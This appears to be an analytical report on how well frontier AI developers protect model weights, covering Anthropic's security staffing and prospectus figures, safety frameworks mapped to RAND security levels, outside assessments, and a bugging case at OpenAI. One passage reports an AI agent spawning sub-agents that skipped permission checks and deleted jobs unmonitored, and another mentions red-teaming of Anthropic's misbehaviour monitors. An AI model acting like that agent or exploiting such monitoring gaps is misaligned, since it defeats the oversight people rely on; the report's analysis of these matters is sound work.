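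State-level protection would presumably take more people than ASL-3. Cedar's security staff for SL5 was assumed to be 23 per cent of its workforce. That figure is invented, but it gives an idea of how far the requirement could rise once a developer has to guard its own rooms and escort its visitors. The range may also be out of date, since Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

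A developer can have the expected share of security staff before it has the expected protection. Anthropic's share was within the 5 to 10 per cent range in May 2024. Five months later, it still described its ASL-3 security controls as plans, although many were already in place.

A percentage is also an awkward way to express a security requirement. If a developer doubles its sales force, it has to hire more security staff to stay at 8 per cent, even though the new salespeople don't change the size or location of its weights or make attackers any stronger. The need for security does rise somewhat, because each new employee has an account that an attacker could take over.

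### People moved from other work

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced a further transfer on 30 November. More than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical team leaders, were moving to projects on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved to such projects, mainly from the teams that train and run the models.

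None of these figures gives the number of people who joined security. Reliability engineers keep a service running and alignment researchers study how models behave, but neither job does much to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a file. If all 100 people in the November transfer went to security, its share of Anthropic's workforce, which was about 5,300 people in September, would rise by nearly 2 percentage points. If a quarter of them did, it would rise by less than half a point.

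The announcements also give the number of people who moved, but not the size of the team they joined or how long they will stay. A transfer barely changes the payroll, so an analyst who compared Anthropic's total staff costs before and after would see no change. If we assume that 100 engineers cost $1 million each per year, Anthropic has redirected work costing $100 million a year towards these projects while paying the same salaries.

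### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's prospectus lets readers compare estimates of its security spending with its other costs. The table combines figures from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, The Indian Express and the AI newsletter thezvi. The line for other operating costs is calculated from these figures.

| Item | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
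| Revenue | Nearly $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| All other operating costs | $5.32 billion | About $8.0 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of the period | $20.28 billion | $131.7 billion |

None of the four accounts gives a figure for security spending. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the filing has no separate line for it, because a security budget would have been news, especially to thezvi, which searched the document for what it revealed about safety. thezvi also found that some financial figures were still blank in the October version, so Anthropic may add detail when it amends the filing.

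Companies usually report costs under broad headings such as research, sales and administration, and security could be spread across all three. Business Today counted about 80 pages describing risks in the 261-page main body of an earlier draft. Investors can therefore read at length about risks without learning how much the company spends to prevent them.

Anthropic spent at most the $8.0 billion of other costs on security outside computing in those six months, but that limit is too high to be useful. The computing line probably includes some security spending too. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, partly written by its model Claude. If Claude rewrites a program to make it safer, the expense is computing time. As AI does more of this work, headcount and payroll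 will reflect less of what a developer spends on security.

Anthropic has told the press only that it made significant investments in securing its weights, according to The Free Press Journal. With operating costs of $17 billion in six months, Anthropic could describe either $50 million or $2 billion as significant.

### OpenAI and the large technology groups

This report has no comparable figure for OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's account of the Financial Times report gives an outside assessment of the company's protection level but no budget or headcount. The recorder case showed that OpenAI can call on a specialist team to search its rooms, but not how many people are on the team or what share of their time they spend protecting models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI may have published such figures elsewhere.

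At a White House meeting in August 2021, Google pledged $10 billion for cybersecurity over five years and Microsoft pledged $20 billion. The pledges average $2 billion and $4 billion a year, several times Cedar's assumed direct cost for SL5. In September 2024, Microsoft reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to improve its security.

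Those sums are not comparable to the cost of protecting AI models. The pledges cover whole companies and, in part, their customers. Google's pledge included help for open-source software. Microsoft sells security products, so some of its $20 billion paid for developing products it expected to sell at a profit. Neither company said how much of its pledge it would have spent anyway. Both pledges predate ChatGPT, so neither company can have set the amount with the theft of today's models in mind.

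Staff counts can also include work that does nothing to protect a model's weights. The figure "the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers" adds together parts of many people's working time, so a programmer who spends half the year fixing flaws in an email product counts as half an engineer.

Even a complete list of a large group's security spending wouldn't show how much of it protects AI models, because much of the protection is shared. The guards at a data centre protect search, email and AI models at the same time, and no accounting rule can establish how much of their pay should count towards the models. For example, a hypothetical technology group spends $4 billion a year on security, and its AI laboratory employs 2 per cent of its staff and uses 25 per cent of its computing. The laboratory's share of the security budget is $80 million if the group allocates it by staff, or $1 billion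 if it allocates it by computing. Closing the laboratory might save only $50 million, because the guards would still have to protect everything else.

These figures measure different things. The $50 million is what Elm spends because it has an AI laboratory, while the $1 billion is one way to value the shared defences the laboratory benefits from. An outsider who wanted to show that Elm neglects its models could use the company's real accounts to support the smallest figure, and Elm's press office could use the same accounts to support the largest.

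Company-wide security figures would be equally hard to interpret at Meta, which runs social networks as well as training models. The developer of the Grok models, long known as xAI, now operates as SpaceXAI. The Indian Express describes it as a SpaceX subsidiary, and a security budget for all of SpaceX would also cover rockets and satellites.

Anthropic's own security budget, if it published one, would understate what it spends on security. It rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the budget would leave out the guards it pays for through that rent.

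| Developer | Money | Staff | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant investments"; no amount | About 8% of employees (May 2024); 5–10% expected for ASL-3 (2024 and 2025); about 150 moved (August 2026), then dozens and more than 100 others (by November 2026) | Security and undefined adjacent work; transfers also cover reliability, privacy, alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
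| OpenAI | No figure to compare | No figure to compare | – |
| Google | $10 billion over five years (pledged 2021) | No figure to compare | The whole group and some public programmes |
| Microsoft | $20 billion over five years (pledged 2021) | Equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers (2024) | The whole group, including products it sells |
| Meta | No figure to compare | No figure to compare | – |
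| xAI | No figure to compare | No figure to compare | – |

### An estimate of Anthropic's security payroll

Anthropic's staffing forecast and prospectus are enough for a rough, illustrative estimate:

Security payroll = N × q × w

N is the number of employees, q is the share who work on security, and w is the yearly cost of each. The estimate uses these assumptions:

- N is 5,300, the headcount at the end of September 2026 that thezvi takes from the prospectus.
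- q is between 5 and 10 per cent, the range Anthropic expected to need for ASL-3. Its actual share in late 2026 is unknown.
- w is between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, including salary, shares and equipment. This is a guess.
- Computing costs for the year are twice the $8.95 billion of the first half, or $17.9 billion.

On these assumptions, Anthropic has between 265 and 530 people in security and related work. They cost between $0.13 billion and $0.80 billion a year, or 0.7 to 4.4 per cent of the company's computing costs. The table also has a row for the 2024 share of 8 per cent.

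| Share of staff | People | Cost at $0.5 million each | Cost at $1 million each | Cost at $1.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 265 | $133 million (0.7% of computing) | $265 million (1.5%) | $398 million (2.2%) |
| 8% | 424 | $212 million (1.2%) | $424 million (2.4%) | $636 million (3.6%) |
| 10% | 530 | $265 million (1.5%) | $530 million (3.0%) | $795 million (4.4%) |

The guess about pay affects the result more than the share of staff does, and it could be too low. Anthropic's operating costs outside computing ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026, or roughly $3 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Those costs also include items such as marketing and offices, so $3 million is a loose upper limit on average pay. If security staff cost that much each, 530 of them would cost $1.6 billion a year.

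The figure for security's share of staff could be too low or too high. Anthropic expected its share to grow beyond 8 per cent, and the 2026 transfers have probably raised it. But the company has also hired quickly, and if its security team grew more slowly than the rest, the share could have fallen below 5 per cent without outsiders knowing.

Doubling Anthropic's computing costs for the first half of 2026 probably understates the full year. The company spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, about $5 billion in the second half and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If the cost rises by another 79 per cent in the second half of 2026, the year's total will be about $25 billion, and the same payroll will be 0.5 to 3.2 per cent of it. The percentage could fall without any cut to security, because computing can grow much faster than the number of people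 needed to protect it.

The estimate also leaves out software licences, outside testers, secure buildings and hardware, and research lost to restrictions. It covers only staff, the first term in Cedar's formula. The other terms could be larger, and part of the last one, lost research, is already visible because Anthropic has delayed training its next model, partly to improve its security.

The main problem in measuring the resource gap is the width of the payroll range. The top estimate exceeds the bottom one by about $660 million, nearly as much as Cedar's assumed cost for staff, sites and development at SL5. If those items would cost Anthropic $350 million a year at SL4, as they would Cedar, Anthropic would be spending about $220 million too little at the low end of the payroll estimate and about $445 million more than it needed to at the high end. It is therefore impossible to tell from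 the public figures whether Anthropic has a resource gap of this kind at SL4, or how large one would be.

### Whether Anthropic could afford more

Anthropic had more money to spend in the first half of 2026 than its headline loss of $80.7 billion suggests. According to The Indian Express, $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge. The estimated value of financing that investors can convert into shares rose with Anthropic's valuation, and the accounts record that rise as a loss although no cash left the company. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to thezvi.

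On 30 June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times as much as at the end of 2025. The highest annual payroll estimate in the table, $795 million, is 0.6 per cent of those holdings. Anthropic could double a security team with that payroll and pay the extra salaries for a decade with about 6 per cent of its holdings.

Anthropic has already committed much of the money. According to The Indian Express, it has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. These commitments total $269.4 billion, about twice Anthropic's holdings, and it must pay most of this even if it doesn't use the computing. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion over the coming decade. If revenue grew more slowly than expected, Anthropic might regret every other long-term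 cost. Even so, ten years of payroll at the highest estimate would add only about 3 per cent to the minimum commitments.

Money is a minor obstacle if state-level protection (SL5) costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a serious one if it costs ten billion, which is far more than Cedar's example suggests. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. Anthropic's operating costs ran at about $34 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so a third would be more than $11 billion. Adding that to existing spending would raise the yearly operating loss from about $1.4 billion to nearly $13 billion. Anthropic could cover this from its cash for several years, but its investors would notice.

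A developer that can afford protection may still lack a financial reason to buy it. In the earlier example, protection that was worth buying for the country lost Cedar money, however much cash Cedar had. Selling shares to the public could add to the pressure on Anthropic to avoid such spending, but its seven founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they could approve an unprofitable security programme over other shareholders' objections. Competitors would still benefit if the programme slowed Anthropic down.

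The staff transfers may indicate that experienced security engineers were scarcer than money for Anthropic in 2026. The company had more than $130 billion in the bank, yet it took engineers away from its products and from model training, the work that brings in its revenue. Moving them may have been the quickest option, since they already knew the systems. But if Anthropic could have hired enough experienced security engineers at short notice, it had little financial reason not to.

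## What developers say about their own protection level

Budgets and headcounts are poor evidence of which attackers a developer can stop. Safety frameworks are more informative, because some name the attackers the developer defends against or cite one of RAND's security levels (SLs). AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI companies' safety policies, compared the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind some time between May 2025 and February 2026. It concluded that the plans amounted to only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI, and that the companies would probably not stick even to those.

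Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The table compares its 2026 documents with AI Lab Watch's older account of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and those two companies may also have changed their rules. The table omits Meta, xAI and Microsoft, but this isn't evidence about their policies.

| Developer and date | Attackers named | Level | What triggers it | Said to be in place? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
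| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2026) | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, unsophisticated insiders | ASL-3, on Anthropic's own scale | Models that significantly help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Yes, since May 2025 | Anthropic; an outside firm reviews its procedures about once a year |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry (July 2026) | The strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, including leading states | Roughly RAND SL4 | Models that can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research | No; a recommendation | Outside review required only in some cases |
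| OpenAI, High standard (2025 or early 2026) | None | No RAND level; AI Lab Watch guessed SL2 or slightly better | Models with "High" capability | Hard to tell, according to AI Lab Watch | OpenAI, which promised to summarise internal and independent audits publicly |
| OpenAI, Critical standard (2025 or early 2026) | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Models that find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or that fully automate AI research | No | – |
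| Google DeepMind (2025 or early 2026) | Only those implied by RAND's levels | SL2 to SL4 | SL4 once people are mostly out of AI research; SL3 slightly earlier | A recommendation | No mechanism |

### Whom ASL-3 should stop

Anthropic first deployed a model under ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 consists of limits on what customers can do with a model and protections for its weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that the weights should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but does not quantify "highly" or "most".

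ASL-3 still does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It also does not cover about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days.

ASL-3 covers a state that scans the internet for unpatched servers and happens to find one of Anthropic's, but not the same state once it has decided to break into Anthropic. OC4 operations are targeted, so Anthropic is not claiming state-level protection.

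Anthropic also promises less under ASL-3 than RAND's SL3 requires, because ASL-3 excludes the insiders whose access matters most. Its actual protection could still be better than it claims, since a company has good reason to promise only what it is sure of.

AI Lab Watch calls the insider exclusion "dubious". It argues that the exclusion probably covers many employees and that many outsiders can hack an employee, so a developer vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those outsiders. Suppose 100 employees can request access and an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of taking over each of their accounts. The attacker then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one account. If Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance falls to 26 per cent.

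The argument is slightly overstated, because an attacker can do less with a stolen account than with a willing employee's help. Anthropic lists ten notable controls in the February report, and several of them are meant to make stolen credentials useless. An attacker who tricks an employee into giving away a password still lacks the employee's hardware security key. An attacker who gets past that needs a device that Anthropic has approved, has to connect from an approved network location, and has to log in again within an hour if the account has special privileges. A request for the weights then goes to a second employee. If that employee approves it, network limits slow the copying of several terabytes, and automated monitoring should flag it.

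The other controls allow only approved software on employees' devices, separate the more sensitive networks from the rest, and prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. Approval by a second person is part of RAND's SL3 benchmark. A limit on outgoing data is part of SL4, but RAND calls for hardware to enforce it, and Anthropic describes only "network-level restrictions", which an attacker who controlled the network equipment might be able to remove.

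In October 2024, Anthropic published a longer list of planned controls, which it called non-binding. The list included fake model weights as bait for intruders, regular searches for listening devices, and laptops bought directly from vetted manufacturers. Anthropic later decided that the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy were "overly rigid", so outsiders can no longer ask whether each control on such a list is in place.

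### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, ASL-3 still does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot stop these attackers and says that no other frontier developer can either.

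Anthropic had already made the first half of this admission six months earlier, in February, when it wrote that stopping such attackers required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is good evidence about Anthropic's own security, because a company gains little by telling spies and customers that its defences are inadequate. Its claim about competitors deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks more forgivable if everyone shares it. Even so, that claim is probably true, since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

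Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder for three reasons, which rud.is calls plausible. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. Stealing the weights is also becoming more attractive compared with other ways of getting at the models, because Anthropic is checking its customers more strictly and making it harder to copy a model by training on its answers.

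The last of these complicates measuring the gap at a single date. A developer that improves its customer checks can attract more attempts to steal the weights, even if its defences around them stay the same.

The report also discloses a model, "Model 2", that nobody outside Anthropic can use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model that Anthropic had given to selected outsiders. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. A rival state would most want this sort of unreleased research model. thezvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions.

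Two incidents in the report bear on how well Anthropic would notice an intruder. In the first, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors' route had by then been open for several weeks, including about two weeks in which it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. The incident doesn't contradict the ASL-3 claim, because nobody took any weights, but Anthropic could not expect a tip from a foreign intelligence service that had broken in.

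In the second incident, according to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters. A disloyal employee who knew about the gap in monitoring could have used it without deleting anything, and Anthropic might not have found out.

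### State-level protection as advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with two lists. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, one list covers what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do.

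SL4 appears only in the industry column, where Anthropic recommends it for models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself promises at least ASL-3 protections. For the second, it promises ambitious "moonshot" security research and records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of disloyal employees or misbehaving models. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had started the moonshot projects. Such research may eventually make SL4 or SL5 cheaper, but a developer can complete it without reaching either level.

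Anthropic's reason is that one careful company cannot make the world safe. If it stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing AI development, but it is less convincing about protecting model weights, because a developer that secures its own model prevents that theft whatever its competitors do. The argument applies to security only to the extent that security slows research, and nobody has measured that slowdown.

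Anthropic would hold itself to the industry standard in some circumstances. It promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are following the recommendations.

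For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendation calls for a strong argument that even users or thieves backed by leading states will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But a model that can do a whole research department's work would surely be a top priority for those states, so making that argument seems to require SL5.

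Anthropic allows the level of protection needed to vary with the attackers. It says that developers and states bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. An agreement with China that both sides could verify might therefore lower the level needed, even if no one built new defenses. Without such an agreement, the strongest plausible attacker is a leading state.

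### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's framework harder to translate into RAND's security levels. The framework's High standard covered sensible topics but did not specify which attackers it should stop, and AI Lab Watch thought outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company met it. The guess of SL2 or slightly better is based on reading the standard, not on inspecting OpenAI's network, so it is a poor measure of the company's actual protection.

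OpenAI introduced stricter security measures in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report. Employees may work only on projects for which they have specific clearance. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model (codenamed Strawberry), staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric entry controls, tightened access to its data centres, and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. It recruited security specialists with military backgrounds, including retired general Paul Nakasone.

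The project rule applies the compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for algorithmic secrets. Keeping systems offline by default is a step towards the isolated networks of SL5, but a system with an approved connection is no longer isolated. OpenAI has not made public how many connections it has approved or what test it uses to approve them. The measures show that OpenAI was willing to accept some inconvenience for its researchers, but the measures don't establish a security level, because RAND's benchmarks require every item to be in place.

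The Decoder links the changes to accusations that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident. Biometric doors would not stop a competitor from training on a model's output, since that requires only a customer's access. The changes make more sense as protection against spies, though a recorder like the one hidden behind OpenAI's television would still pick up whatever people say in the room, including about projects that the person who hid it isn't cleared for.

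Google DeepMind's framework was the easiest of the three to compare with RAND's scale because it used the same levels. It recommended SL4 for models that can do almost all AI research without people, and about SL3 for models slightly less capable than that. AI Lab Watch found no details that made the plans credible and no way to hold the company to them. In the framework, DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations to the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

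OpenAI similarly reserved the right to lower its own requirements if a competitor released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and remain better protected than the competitor. The last condition is hard to apply to security because OpenAI would need to know how well the competitor protects its weights, which the competitor has good reason to keep secret.

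### Promises that changed

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. It had not published a full definition when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its policy defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but the 2023 promise had also covered the tests that would give early warning of those capabilities.

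Anthropic had planned to require protection against states at ASL-4, so the missing definition left that requirement unspecified. The next version of the policy, the February 2026 rewrite, relies on arguments for safety instead of a ladder of levels. Protecting model weights against states thus went from a future requirement for Anthropic to a recommendation for everyone, and Anthropic never specified what it would involve.

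In May 2025, Anthropic also widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 does not require it to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version that took effect on 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic called this a minor revision. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and needed to declare that it met ASL-3. That is a guess about motive, but the timing supports it, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month.

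Anthropic has also redefined both thresholds at which it recommends SL4, the one for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July, in each case to "better track the threat model of concern". thezvi considers the new research threshold acceptable but worries that the weapons threshold now focuses on one route to a weapon and neglects others. thezvi expects Anthropic and its competitors to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. This flexibility may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes the thresholds poor predictors of when a developer will have SL4.

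When Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could walk it back without public scrutiny, Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could update its policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission. Outsiders can trace the changes through the marked-up copies Anthropic publishes of most new versions, but they have no power to prevent those changes.

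Policy changes have made Anthropic more open. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and since July it has had to mark each redaction. The admission about state attackers and the accounts of the two incidents resulted from this policy.

### Which claims an outsider can check

Anyone can check what the policies say and when the wording changed. It is harder to check whether a control exists, and harder still to check whether it would withstand a given attacker. According to rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report, without identifying the six. The February list had one such redaction, on the rule requiring a second employee's approval. The increase might reflect new weaknesses, or Anthropic may only have become more careful about what it reveals to potential thieves.

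Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report. Reviewers must be independent and experienced in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. They don't need to know anything about defending a network, although Anthropic may divide the report among reviewers with different expertise. Even a thorough review of the models could therefore add little about the security of their weights.

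A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring that Anthropic uses to catch misbehaving models. They found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise suggests that an outsider with access can learn a good deal in a short time, but it did not test defences against a state trying to steal model weights.

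Employees are another check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. They now receive a version with minimal redactions. This change makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people can object based on the full report.

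OpenAI's promised public summaries of audits would be the obvious thing to check. AI Lab Watch doubted they would be of much use because, it says, OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before.

AI Lab Watch wanted developers to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit openly when they fell short of it. It did not ask any company to adopt SL5 unilaterally, since it thought SL5 would slow development and make that company less competitive. Anthropic's two columns come close to what AI Lab Watch wanted, but Anthropic named SL4 for AI that could replace its researchers altogether, whereas AI Lab Watch expected developers to name SL5 for AI that makes a company's staff ten times faster.

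## What outsiders can tell about the level attained

The most widely quoted outside estimate appeared on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. Accounts of it by Daily Sabah, Gupta, World Journal and Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* do not specify who made the assessments, when, or whether the assessors went inside the companies. The phrase "just below SL3" could therefore be based on anything from a month of attacking OpenAI's network to a reading of its published policies.

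Brianna Rosen was the only named person to give a level. She told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta says she has studied their security practices but doesn't explain how she did so. She may have seen the same assessments as the two unnamed people, or been one of them, so her statement may not be independent evidence.

In the replies Newsit relays, neither company gives a level or disputes the reported one. OpenAI said that protecting its models was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI. Anthropic accepted that it had to invest more to withstand advanced state attackers, as it had already admitted in August.

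"At or just below SL3" is also imprecise because it covers two levels. RAND's scale has no half levels, so a developer that meets all but one item of the SL3 benchmark is at SL2, like the invented firm Alder. The distance to SL4 could therefore be one level or two. The phrase also describes two companies with different buildings, networks and staff rules, and they are unlikely to have exactly the same weaknesses.

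### Earlier estimates

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, while others were much lower. She called this her own estimate and gave no method, but her work on the SL5 Task Force puts her in contact with the companies. She also leads an effort to get them to SL5, so she has a reason to stress how far they have to go.

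She said in her talk that researchers' laptops and other hardware sometimes still held model weights. This detail is more useful than the estimate because RAND's SL3 benchmark requires weights to be stored centrally on dedicated devices. Any developer that allowed them elsewhere in 2025 was therefore at SL2 or lower, however good its other defences were.

| Who | Date | Estimate | Method | Access |
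|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish | 2024 | Most developers at SL2 to SL3 | Personal judgement | Worked on Anthropic's security until 2022 |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; some much lower | Personal judgement | Contact with developers |
| AI Lab Watch | 2025 or early 2026 | OpenAI's High standard at SL2 or slightly better | Reading the company's framework | Public documents |
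| Unnamed assessors | Reported December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brianna Rosen | December 2026 | Neither company fully at SL3 | Study of the companies' practices | Unknown |

The estimates barely change between 2024 and the end of 2026. Security may have improved anyway, because a developer can add many controls without completing the next benchmark. Anthropic's security team grew from a few dozen people to probably several hundred over roughly the same period. The scale therefore seems too coarse to reflect much of what the companies have done.

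AI Lab Watch's guess is about a written standard, not OpenAI's actual defences. Any security grade based on published policies has the same limitation, so a company that rewrote its policy to promise less would get a lower grade even if its defences stayed the same.

### When raters agree

Five estimates that agree look like strong evidence. How strong they are depends on whether the raters learned about the companies separately.

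Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be at SL2 or SL3. An inspector who picks the right level 80 per cent of the time examines the developer and picks SL3. The odds in favour of SL3 rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If two more equally accurate inspectors do their own examinations and also pick SL3, each result multiplies the odds by four, bringing them to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98 per cent.

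Now suppose that all three people read only the developer's risk report, and that the report gives the right impression 80 per cent of the time. If they read it carefully, they will always agree. The odds stay at 4 to 1 however many people read it, because the second and third readers will repeat any mistake in the report.

The real raters fall somewhere in between. Ladish and Thiergart had contacts inside the industry, while AI Lab Watch relied on public documents. But they all use RAND's scale and work in the same small field. The press accounts of December 2026 add nothing to the count because they all repeat one newspaper article.

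The raters' agreement is still some evidence. Thiergart and Rosen both claim some knowledge beyond the companies' public documents, so they might well have disagreed with the other raters if one company's security were far better than those documents suggest. But an outsider should treat the table as one or two independent assessments of the companies' security, not five.

### Recordings from an executive meeting room

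Criminal cases offer a different kind of evidence, because investigators can seize computers and prosecutors have to defend their claims in court. The most recent case involves a recorder that OpenAI found behind a television on 30 September 2026.

OpenAI's security team found the device about two days after someone installed it, but if prosecutors' later court filings are right, someone was recording the company's meetings for weeks before it noticed. On 23 November, prosecutors said that the accused engineer's personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He had apparently sorted them by date, made AI transcripts of some, and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat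 în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts the total at more than 160 hours.

Antena 3 also reports that staff found the recorder during a routine check. Either the checks were too infrequent to catch the earlier recording, or no recorder was in place when the team checked. The second is quite possible. The engineer's phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors also cite notes suggesting he planned to collect his devices before leaving the company.

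OpenAI also had earlier clues. The US Department of Justice alleges that the company's cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it. He had repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. Nobody seems to have connected these clues until the recorder was found.

The company did much better once it knew what to look for. On 5 October, cameras showed the engineer checking behind the television, and later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

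It is unclear whether any of this was a state operation. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. But they told the court in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The following week, a prosecutor said the engineer did have trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" for now. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, his lawyer denies any special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

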